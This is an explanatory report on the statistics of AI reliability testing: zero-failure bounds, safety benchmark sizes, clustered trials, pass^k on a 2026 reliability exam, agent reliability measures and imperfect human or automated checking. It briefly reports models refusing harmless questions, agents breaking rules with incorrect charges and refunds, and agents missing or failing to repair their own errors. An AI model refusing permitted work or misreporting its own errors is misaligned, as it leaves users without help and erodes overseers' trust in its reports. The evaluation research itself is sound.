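Some mistakes are so expensive that a customer needs to know about them even if they are rare. One example is a misplaced decimal point, which would turn a payment of 1,242 into one of 12,420. Suppose none of M's six wrong totals had this mistake, so M made it 0 times in 200.

If M misplaces the decimal point on a fraction p of invoices, it handles one invoice without this mistake with probability 1 − p, and n independent invoices with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper limit for p is the rate at which a clean result would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

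(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 200 invoices, p is 1.5 per cent. At any higher rate, M would have made the mistake at least once in more than 95 per cent of such tests. Dividing 3 by n gives almost the same answer, which is why statisticians call this the rule of three. A customer with 10,000 invoices a year could still have about 150 misplaced decimal points.

Solving the equation for n gives the number of clean trials needed to bring the upper limit below a chosen rate. It takes 299 trials for 1 per cent, 2,995 for 0.1 per cent, and almost 30,000 for 0.01 per cent. If M made the mistake once in 2,995 trials, the upper limit would rise from 0.1 to about 0.16 per cent.

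*Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) derives the figure of 2,995 for false alarms by software that detects AI-written text. The derivation requires the tester to fix the number of trials in advance. If the invoice company started again after each failure, it would eventually get 2,995 clean trials in a row even if M's true rate were 0.1 per cent, because each new attempt has a 5 per cent chance of success. The probability that M's rate is below 0.1 per cent also depends on what was known about M before the test, so the limit doesn't mean that this probability is 95 per cent.

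### Clean results on public safety tests

Safety evaluators often send a model a fixed list of harmful requests and count the harmful responses. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates the probability that a model with a known rate of harmful responses would produce none during the test, and calls this the false-certification probability. The formula is again (1 − p)ⁿ. In this table, the column for 200 prompts applies the formula to a test as small as the invoice test. The other figures are Kaur's.

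| True rate of harmful responses | 200 prompts | 520 prompts (AdvBench) | 2,100 prompts (SafetyBench) | 10,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 13.4% | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 81.9% | 59.4% | 12.2% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 98.0% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% |

StrongREJECT, another public suite, has 313 prompts, and a model that responds harmfully to 1 in 1,000 prompts would pass it without a harmful response 73.1 per cent of the time. But for a rate of 1 in 100, seven of the eight suites that Kaur examined are large enough to keep the chance of false certification below 5 per cent. Kaur therefore disagrees with critics who consider safety benchmarks close to worthless, since they can be large enough to test for common kinds of harm, though they are far too small for rare ones.

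The percentages depend only on the number of prompts and on harm rates that Kaur assumed, so they don't describe how any real model did. Two of the suites don't count harmful responses. SafetyBench is a multiple-choice test, and the 250 prompts in XSTest are harmless requests that a model should not refuse.

Detecting an improvement takes more prompts than ruling out a high rate. If a new version of a model cuts the rate of harmful responses from 1 to 0.5 per cent, AdvBench would detect this only 22.6 per cent of the time. Detecting it 80 per cent of the time would take about 3,700 prompts for each version. Kaur's calculation treats the two versions as if they had answered separate sets of prompts, so a paired comparison might need fewer.

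Kaur also argues that a clean result can be stronger evidence than a single harmful response. If the true rate is either 1 or 0.5 per cent, a clean result on 520 prompts is about 14 times as probable at the lower rate. But one harmful response is also about seven times as probable at the lower rate, because a model with a 1 per cent rate would produce about five on average. Both results favour the lower rate, so comparing them doesn't show that good news is stronger evidence than bad news. If the true rate is either 0.1 or 0.05 per cent, a clean result is only 1.3 times as probable at the lower rate and should hardly change anyone's mind.

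### Zeros without a denominator

Readers can compute an upper limit on the failure rate only if they know the number of trials. In *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, Singh (2026) selected one safety claim from each of several developers' documents, covering January 2025 to August 2026. Singh looked for zero or near-zero results at eight developers. Many of these results concern dangerous abilities such as hacking, so a success by the model is the bad outcome.

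Three developers reported the number of attempts behind a score of zero. OpenAI's o3-mini succeeded in 0 of 10 attempts at one task involving AlphaFold, a program that predicts protein structures. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 0 of 4 reverse-engineering challenges with 30 attempts at each, and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 0 of 13 hacking challenges with 5 to 30 attempts at each.

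The zero-failure formula would give upper limits of 26, 53 and 21 per cent. Singh warns against treating these counts as if they came from independent trials. The 26 per cent limit applies at most to further attempts at the same task. The other two would apply to other challenges only if the developers had drawn theirs at random from a larger collection, so even these high limits may be too low.

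The selected claims from Amazon, xAI, Meta and Microsoft did not include the number of trials. Microsoft, for example, reported a 0 per cent defect rate for self-harm in its Phi-4-Mini model. That could mean no failures in 50 trials, which is consistent with a true failure rate of up to 5.8 per cent, or no failures in 50,000. It could also mean four failures in 1,000, rounded down. For the eighth developer, Mistral, Singh found no suitable document among 50 news posts.

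This audit doesn't show how common the problem is, because Singh looked for zeros and took the earliest suitable document from each developer. A number missing from one claim may appear elsewhere. But Kaur found a similar problem in a preliminary check of nine public documents, where only one harm rate came with an exact numerator and denominator.

### When 200 items count for fewer

These formulas assume that the trials are independent, so that a failure on one invoice doesn't make a failure on another more likely. Suppose the 200 invoices come from 20 suppliers, ten from each, and each supplier uses one layout. If M misreads one invoice in a strange layout, it will probably misread others in that layout.

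Statisticians correct for this with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of items in each group and ρ is the correlation between results within a group. With ten invoices per supplier and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1.9. Dividing 200 by 1.9 gives an effective sample of about 105 invoices, and the interval around M's 97 per cent widens to roughly 91.7 to 98.9 per cent. If M treated all of a supplier's invoices alike, the correlation would be 1 and the effective sample only 20. The upper limit on the failure rate after a test with no failures would then be 14 per cent instead of 1.5.

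Kaur describes the effective sample as an approximation and recommends a statistical model of the groups when the correlation matters. Another option is to resample whole groups. For the invoices, software would draw 20 suppliers at random, allowing repeats, and compute M's score on all their invoices. It would do this thousands of times and take the middle 95 per cent of the scores as the interval. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) uses this as its main method because the same programming problems recur in its data. Its simulations of a similar interval suggest that the resampled interval may be too narrow for rates below about 10 per cent. The method is useless when the test finds no failures, because every resample also contains none.

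Repeated attempts at one item also form a group. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which Kaur examines, reports that the model gave a response more harmful than a fixed refusal on 4 of 328 prompts. That gives an interval of 0.33 to 3.09 per cent for the share of prompts that can produce a harmful response. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, and what matters to users is the share of responses that are harmful. If all the responses to the other 324 prompts were harmless, between 4 and 20 of the 1,640 responses were harmful. The card doesn't give the exact number, so readers can't calculate the rate per response.

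### Trials from the conditions of use

A test can have thousands of independent trials and still miss a common failure if the customer's invoices differ from the test's. Suppose 5 per cent of a customer's invoices are handwritten and M misplaces the decimal point on a fifth of those, or 1 per cent of all the customer's invoices. If the company tested M on 2,995 typed invoices, it could find no errors and calculate an upper limit of 0.1 per cent, which is ten times too low for this customer.

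Kaur compared the prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench, two public suites of harmful requests, with 9,089 real messages to chatbots. By two measures of text similarity, the suites' prompts resembled each other more than three times as closely as they resembled the real messages. This shows that the suites don't represent ordinary use. They are meant to represent what attackers send, and they may do so, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to check them against.

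Even with a perfect sample, the limit applies only to what the evaluator counted. It doesn't establish construct validity, and a rate per invoice doesn't show whether M would get the same invoice right every time.

### What safety engineers found in 1993

Aircraft engineers faced the problem of rare failures long before language models existed. A common requirement for critical equipment on passenger aircraft was fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10 per cent chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

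In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 NASA paper, Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test software with an assumed failure probability of one in a billion on a ten-hour flight. At that rate, software fails once in about ten billion hours on average. It would take more than 1.1 million years for a single test unit to produce its first failure, or 114 years with ten thousand units running side by side.

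They found one exception: if a system receives only one input a month but can process a test input in a tenth of a second, testing would take 16 days. M is closer to this exception than to an autopilot, because the company can test it on thousands of invoices in parallel. The main difficulty is finding thousands of realistic invoices with correct answers.

*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) gives a formula for an observer who starts with no relevant knowledge. If the software has run for t₀ hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another t hours without failing is t₀/(t₀ + t). After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 is 50 per cent. By the same formula, a customer who knows nothing else about M and has seen it handle 200 invoices without misplacing a decimal point should give it about a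 2 per cent chance of handling the next 10,000 without misplacing one.

Engineers hoped to reach very low failure rates by having separate teams write versions of a program and taking a majority vote of their outputs. If three versions each fail independently on one input in a million, two or more fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson that tested this idea with 27 versions of a program and a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini explain that this is partly because some inputs are hard for everyone.

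M and N show the same pattern. M failed on 3 per cent of the invoices and N on 6 per cent. If their failures were independent, both would be expected to fail on fewer than one invoice in 500, but both failed on three in 200. If they gave the same wrong totals on those invoices, comparing their answers would not reveal the mistakes.

Littlewood and Strigini (2011) explain in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that the limit on what testing can show depends on the system and on how much evidence people can practically collect. They write that their 1993 paper set no fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 uses, although readers often thought it did. Cheap computing has made much longer tests possible, but the doubt then shifts to whether the harness and the grader work correctly. If one entry in every thousand in the answer key were wrong, even a perfect model would appear to fail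 about three times in 2,995 trials.

### Evidence beyond the clean trials

Better-designed tests can reduce the number of trials needed. In an example from Kaur, which uses invented numbers, an expert attack succeeds against 90 per cent of unsafe models and 10 per cent of safe ones, so a single failed attack is nine times as probable against a safe model as against an unsafe one. An evaluator would need a fixed list of about 4,400 prompts to get equally strong evidence when choosing between harm rates of 0.1 and 0.05 per cent. But the evaluator has to know both of the attack's success rates, which means trying it on models already known to be safe or unsafe. Also, a hundred connected messages from an expert count as only one trial.

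*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) makes failures more common so that they can be measured. It covers models that developers have trained further to make a security failure rarer, and in which 2,000 attempts typically produce no failure. The method reverses the effect of that training on the model's token scores until failures are frequent enough to count, then uses them to estimate the original rate. The estimate depends on the calculation that connects the altered model to the real one. Outsiders also need access to the token scores, which rules out many commercial models.

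Prior evidence can also help, because the simplest version of Littlewood and Strigini's formula counts earlier experience as extra hours of failure-free testing. If an older version of M had handled 1,800 invoices without a misplaced decimal point and all of that experience applied to the new version, the new version's 200 clean invoices would count as 2,000. But it is hard to decide how much of the experience applies. Littlewood and Strigini found no convincing measure of similarity between two pieces of software. They also warn that a short test adds little support to a very strong claim. For example, someone who concludes from a thousand hours of testing that a program typically runs for a million hours before failing must essentially have believed that before the test.

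Confidence can also grow in stages. The customer's accountants could check all of M's first 3,000 totals before anyone pays them. These invoices come from real use, so they make the sample larger and more representative. If none has a misplaced decimal point, the customer can relax the checks for the next few thousand. Littlewood and Strigini accept that some systems may start work under less strict requirements, if people openly treat this as a decision about acceptable risk. By their formula, though, if M has handled some number of invoices without a failure, there is about a 50% chance that it will fail at least once in the same number again.

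It is unclear how much of the old evidence still applies to a new version of M. Srivastava (2026) proposes in *R-BED* that each piece of evidence be tied to an exact configuration of the system, with an expiry date and a list of the parts the evidence depends on. A change would then invalidate only the evidence that depends on the changed part. Srivastava acknowledges that nobody has tested whether the framework improves decisions. The framework may not save much work for M, because almost all the evidence depends on the model.

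Monitoring after release can catch failures that the test missed, but the same arithmetic applies to spot checks. If M misplaces the decimal point on 0.1 per cent of invoices and the accountants check a random 500 out of 10,000, there is a 61 per cent chance that they find no such mistake. Suppliers will complain if they are underpaid, but may not report being paid ten times too much.

It may be easier to limit the harm from a failure than to prove that the failure is rare. Littlewood and Strigini cite guidelines for British nuclear power that never allow designers to assume that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands, so designers add separate safety mechanisms. The customer's payment software could hold any payment of more than three times a supplier's usual amount until a person approves it. That would stop most payments that are ten times too large, even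 if M made the mistake on 1.5 per cent of invoices. New suppliers have no usual amount, so a person would have to check their first invoices.

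## Whether a score carries over to repeated use

A customer who holds unusually large payments still has to decide how many of M's ordinary totals to check, and that depends on how often M gets a long run of them right. If M gets 97 per cent of totals right and its attempts are independent, it gets 16 in a row right only about 61 per cent of the time (0.97¹⁶).

### Pass@k and pass^k

Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. For a single attempt, both equal the ordinary success rate. As k grows, pass@k rises and pass^k falls.

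Suppose M attempts item 17 six times and gets it right five times. An evaluator can estimate both measures for k = 4 by imagining a random draw of four of the six stored attempts. There are 15 possible draws, and five of them leave out the failure, so pass^4 is 5/15, or one third. Every draw contains at least three successes, so pass@4 is 1. For c successes in n attempts, the formulas are:

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

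pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, and it is zero when b is larger than a.

Schmid, in *Pass@k vs Pass^k*, uses a simpler formula that raises the observed success rate to the power k, which gives (5/6)⁴, or 48 per cent, for the same six attempts. It overestimates pass^4 on average. If M's true success rate on an item were 50 per cent, its chance of four successes in a row would be 6.25 per cent. Over many sets of six attempts, the counting formula would average exactly this figure, while the simpler one would average 13 per cent. A report that quotes pass^4 therefore has to state which formula it used.

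The 61 per cent figure applies to 16 different invoices drawn at random, but not necessarily to 16 attempts at the same invoice. In the earlier case where M's results vary on only ten of the 200 invoices, M always gets 188 right, so for an invoice picked at random, it would get all 16 attempts right about 94 per cent of the time. With an average score of 97 per cent, this figure could be anywhere between 61 and 97 per cent, so the evaluator has to measure it by running each item repeatedly.

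### Humanity's First Exam

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) reports this measurement for questions that people are supposed to find easy. The team works at Google, which launched the test on 24 November 2026. The test has 544 prompts in 136 families, each with a seed prompt and three variants that change names, order or layout but require the same skill. In one family, every prompt shows a text in coloured letters. The task in one prompt is to name the colour of the third letter of each word, and in another to name the colours of the vowels. Other families involve counting objects, following arrows, sorting lists or obeying a formatting rule. More than half of the prompts (316) include an image.

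Each of 18 models answered every prompt six times, without tools and with the provider's default sampling settings. The strictest measure, family pass^4, is the product of the pass^4 values for the four prompts in a family, which gives the probability that all 16 attempts succeed. If a model fails one of its six attempts at one prompt, the family's score drops to one third, even if the other three prompts are perfect.

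The top five models scored 96 to 98 per cent on a single attempt. When all 16 attempts in a family had to succeed, their scores averaged 85.8 per cent and ranged from 80.5 to 92.4. The last column of this table shows the 16-attempt score expected if every attempt were independent and equally likely to succeed. The other figures are from Kelly and colleagues.

| Model | One attempt | At least one of four | All four | All 16 in a family | All 16 if independent |
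|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% | 70% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 97.0% | 93.8% | 80.5% | 49% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 95.3% | 91.5% | 73.7% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 94.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% | 23% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 83.6% | 52.6% | 18.6% | 0.2% |

The real scores are much better than those in the last column because failures cluster on particular prompts. GPT-6.2 Astra scores almost the same whether it must succeed on just one of four attempts or on all four, so its results hardly vary from run to run. It gets about 2 per cent of the prompts wrong nearly every time. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall in the family score comes from prompts that a model failed on all six attempts, and the other half from prompts with mixed results.

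Because leading models solve nearly every task family at least once, Kelly and colleagues conclude that they rarely fail for lack of ability. But their measure counts a family as solved if any one of 16 attempts succeeds, on any of the four prompts. A model that always miscounts the keys in one picture but always counts them correctly in the other three still gets full credit for the family. For most of GPT-6.2 Astra's remaining failures, it seems more accurate to say that the model can't do the particular prompt.

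A model's failure on one prompt is also a poor predictor of failure on the other three. Among the top 12 models, 61 to 85 per cent of the families with any failure had failures on only one prompt. Different models often fail the same prompt, as in a family about spatial reasoning where 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. This suggests that the invoice company would learn more from trying four versions of item 17 four times each than from trying the original 16 times.

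Small differences in settings also matter more under the strict measure. Low reasoning effort reduced GPT-6.2 Astra's single-attempt score by 2.9 points and its family score by 18.1 points.

### Refusals, the judge and the human baseline

A rollout can fail without a wrong answer if the model refuses, its response is cut off or the software has an error. Counting all such failures as correct would raise Claude Opus 5.5's family score from 63.0 to 67.4 per cent, but would change the ranking only by swapping three pairs of adjacent models. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on 1.6 per cent of its rollouts, and only Anthropic's models refused. Kelly and colleagues count refusals as failures because the questions are harmless. This is reasonable for someone who needs an answer every time, but a refusal is easier to notice than a wrong answer.

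Gemini 3.1 Pro graded the answers against a key or a list of requirements. To check the grades, Kelly and colleagues had Claude Fable 5.2 read one rejected answer from each of the 1,492 combinations of model and prompt that had at least one. They estimated that about 3 per cent of the rejected answers, or 0.3 per cent of all rollouts, may have been correct. Gemini therefore seldom rejected correct answers. The audit can't show whether it accepted wrong ones, because Claude read only rejected answers. Claude was also one of the models in the ranking.

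Four people tried each seed prompt with pen and paper, and typically needed about a minute. They got 90.8 per cent of their attempts at the final seeds right, which is lower than the top models' scores. Even this figure is inflated, because Kelly and colleagues kept only families whose seed at least three of the four people had solved. On all 315 candidate seeds, people got 80.3 per cent right.

The exam shows that leading models still make mistakes on simple questions, but it does not show that people make fewer. Nobody asked the same people to answer four variants four times each, so there is no human figure to compare with the 92.4 per cent. All four people solved 86 of the 136 final seeds, or 63 per cent.

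### What an outsider can learn from the public part

Google has published 28 of the families (112 prompts) and keeps the other 108 private. Outsiders can read the public questions, run models on them and use the judge's instructions, which the paper prints in full, but they can't measure reliability nearly as precisely as Google can.

With 28 families instead of 136, the margin of error should be about 2.2 times as wide (√(136/28)). Gemini 4 Carbon's family score of 80.5 per cent has a margin of 6.4 points on the full exam, so an outsider with only the 28 families would have a margin of about 14 points. That interval, roughly 66 to 95 per cent, would include the scores of the top 11 models.

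This estimate assumes the public families were drawn at random, but they were not. Kelly and colleagues grouped the seed prompts by category and difficulty, then chose the ones that best separated the models they had tested. Such prompts should help an outsider rank models, but the average score on them could be higher or lower than on the whole exam.

Kelly and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.97 between scores on the public part and scores on the complete exam. This is weaker evidence of agreement than it looks, because the complete exam includes the public part. A rank correlation also ignores differences in level, so every model could score ten points lower on the private families without changing it. Google could settle this by reporting each model's scores on the public and private parts separately, which wouldn't reveal any private questions. Those scores would also be a baseline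 for detecting contamination, now that developers can train on the public families.

The exam's variant selection is already hard to repeat. Gemini 3.5 Flash was one of the models used for it, but Google retired that model before the final evaluation and redirected its requests to Gemini 3.6 Flash.

### Items chosen because models failed them

Even a perfectly precise score on the exam would not estimate how often models fail in ordinary use. Suppose the invoice company collects 10,000 invoices, finds 200 that an older version of M got wrong, and publishes those as its test. The new version gets 120 of the 200 right and makes only 20 mistakes on the other 9,800. It scores 60 per cent on the test, although it gets 99 per cent of all the invoices right.

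Kelly and colleagues selected their prompts in a similar way. They kept a seed only if at least one of five models failed it at least once in four attempts, and they applied the same rule to variants with seven models. The rule admits some prompts that models rarely fail. A seed that all five models got right 95 per cent of the time would still have a 64 per cent chance of at least one failure in the 20 attempts. But the rule excludes nearly everything that models always get right, which may be most of what people ask them. They also required a failure to have "shock value", meaning that it looks absurd coming from such a capable model.

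Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that the exam is not a uniform sample of everyday questions. They point out that 16 of the 18 ranked models came out after they had finished collecting prompts. Those models' scores therefore weren't lowered by chance failures during selection, but this doesn't make the prompts typical, since newer models can share the weaknesses of older ones. The choice of models that filtered the variants may also have affected the ranking. Three were Google's, three were Anthropic's and one was OpenAI's, so the exam may contain more prompts that expose weaknesses in Google's and Anthropic's models.

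The next prompts will probably have the same bias. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the launch came with a three-week competition offering $50,000 in prizes for tasks that leading models still fail. Such a competition is a good way to find faults, but not to estimate how common they are.

### Four dimensions of agent reliability

The exam covers single questions, but a customer may want an agent that reads an invoice, looks up the supplier and enters the payment. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) borrows four dimensions of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The researchers first posted the study in February 2026 and later extended it to 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

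| Dimension | Question | How the team measured it |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the agent behave the same way each time? | Five runs of every task, compared by result, actions and cost |
| Robustness | Does it cope with changed conditions? | Five rewordings of each instruction, simulated faults with a probability of 20 per cent, and altered data formats |
| Predictability | Can it tell when it is likely to fail? | The agent's own confidence rating after each task, compared with the result |
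| Safety | How serious are its failures? | A language model's review of the logs for broken rules, with a severity rating |

The agents worked on 165 tasks from GAIA, a test for general assistants that involves web browsing and files, and 26 from τ-bench, a simulation of airline customer service. The original τ-bench set had 50 tasks, but an earlier audit found errors in the other 24.

Rabanser and colleagues measure consistency separately from accuracy by computing (2p − 1)² for each task, where p is the share of runs that succeed. Five successes in five runs score 1, four score 0.36 and three score 0.04. Five failures also score 1, because users can plan for an agent that always fails the same task. With only five runs per task, an agent that succeeded at random half the time would still average 0.2. The team corrected this calculation after four readers found a mistake in an earlier version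 of the paper.

Over 24 months of model releases, overall reliability improved much less than accuracy, rising moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Agents that could solve a task often did not solve it on every run, even at temperature zero where that setting was available. They usually chose similar kinds of action from run to run but in a different order. Most handled simulated faults well, but many did worse when the same request was reworded.

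The agents' confidence matched their average success rate more closely in recent models. But on GAIA, recent models were no better at identifying which tasks they had failed, and some of the newest were worse. On τ-bench, newer models broke fewer rules. The most common violations were incorrect charges and refunds.

The overall score averages consistency, predictability and robustness. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately so that good average behaviour can't hide a rare disaster. The average probably understates progress, because two of the three robustness measures were already near their maximum for most models. A third of the consistency score depends on which actions the agent took and in what order, which may not matter to a customer who only wants the right total. The low consistency of results is more worrying than the flat average.

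The study also stops before the current generation of models, at GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. On Humanity's First Exam, GPT-5.5 answered 89.4 per cent of the questions correctly at least once in four attempts and 79.2 per cent correctly all four times. For GPT-6.2 Astra, that gap of ten points has shrunk to 0.4. Part of the improvement comes from selection, since GPT-5.5 was used to help filter the prompts. The exam also consists of simple questions, so its results may not hold for agent tasks. Still, consistency can improve quickly along with ability.

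Rabanser and colleagues argue that until agents are perfectly accurate, two with the same accuracy can be very different to work with. They accept that a model with perfect accuracy would also be perfectly consistent, but say that agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks. If M always fails on invoices from one supplier, the customer can send those to a person, but if it fails on different invoices each time, nobody knows which to check.

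### The advice to NIST

The Princeton researchers sent their findings to NIST on 31 March 2026, the last day for comments on its draft guide to automated benchmarks. The draft concentrates on measuring capabilities. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) makes six main requests:

1. List reliability beside capability as a standard objective of an evaluation.
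2. Help evaluators judge whether a benchmark supports repeated runs and changed conditions.
3. Make reliability a principle of protocol design, with repeated runs, reworded prompts and confidence ratings.
4. Explain how to analyse variation between runs and report the worst outcomes.
5. Treat the release of full transcripts as a condition for evaluating safety, because a final score can't show that an agent skipped an identity check.
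6. Warn readers that higher accuracy doesn't imply higher reliability.

The draft presents the number of attempts per item mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. Princeton University wants repeated attempts to be a basic requirement. This is practical for a small test, since five runs of the invoice test take only 1,000 responses. For agents that work for hours, it could mean testing fewer tasks, and the guide would have to explain when that is worthwhile.

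According to the comment, errors in the answer key also distort predictability more than they distort other measures. If M gives a correct total with high confidence and the key is wrong, M looks overconfident as well as mistaken.

The international network's best-practice document, NAAIMES (2026), already refers evaluators to the paper by Rabanser and colleagues for questions about agents.

### When errors are cheap to catch

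Many users don't need 16 successes in a row. A programmer whose test suite reliably rejects bad code can ask a model for four solutions and keep one that passes, so pass@4 is the relevant measure. Rabanser and colleagues make a related distinction between augmentation, where a person approves the output, and automation, where the output takes effect directly. Princeton University's comment gives 90 per cent accuracy as an example of a level that may be enough for augmentation but inadequate for automation.

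The consequences of an error matter as much as the chance of catching it. If each wrong total costs the customer about the same to correct, the customer can plan with just the average of three errors per 100 invoices, and pass^16 adds nothing. If the bank rejects a whole batch of 50 payments because of one error, M's chance of a clean batch is only 22 per cent. The number of attempts in the measure should match the number that must succeed together. The 16 in Humanity's First Exam comes from its design (four prompts, four attempts each), not from how anyone uses a system.

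So the objection is right about some uses. It assumes, though, that somebody or something really does catch the errors. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (2026) gives a formula for the success rate of a step after an imperfect check:

p′ = p(1 − fb) + (1 − p)cr

Here p is the success rate before the check. The checker flags a share c of errors and repairs a share r of those. It also flags a share f of correct results and spoils a share b of those. Suppose the checker flags 90 per cent of M's wrong totals and repairs half of them, but also flags 5 per cent of the correct ones and spoils a tenth of those. M's success rate rises from 97 to 97.9 per cent, and its chance of 16 correct totals in a row rises from 61 to 71 per cent. If the checker flagged 20 per cent of the correct totals instead, the success rate would fall from 97 to 96.4 per cent.

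Repairing only half of the flagged errors is a realistic assumption for an agent that checks its own work. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) tested ten agents on command-line tasks. Their error reports were correct 93 per cent of the time on average, but the agents repaired only 49 per cent of the errors they correctly found. They also missed many errors.

People miss errors too. In the user studies in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), participants who read through an agent's steps missed small errors with large effects. A redesigned display helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. In an experiment described in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), 36 people overseeing a coding agent were also confident while they missed hidden defects.

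Systems with similar accuracy can need very different amounts of human review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two systems whose unaided accuracy differed by 0.3 points. To reach a reliability target of 76 per cent, one needed 39.2 per cent human review and the other 29.6 per cent.

The mistakes models made in Humanity's First Exam suggest that many errors would be hard to spot. In about 40 per cent of the failed combinations of model and prompt, the answer was off by one or had a single wrong element (32 per cent with a second model judge). Only 4 per cent of wrong responses declined to give a definite answer. But people did best on the questions about images, where the models did worst, so a human check may catch many of the errors that a second model would repeat.

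The customer can measure the catch rate directly. Its manager could slip 50 wrong totals, with mistakes like the ones M makes, into the accountants' normal work and count how many they catch. The customer would then not have to rely on a catch rate measured on other models' mistakes, which may be easier to spot.
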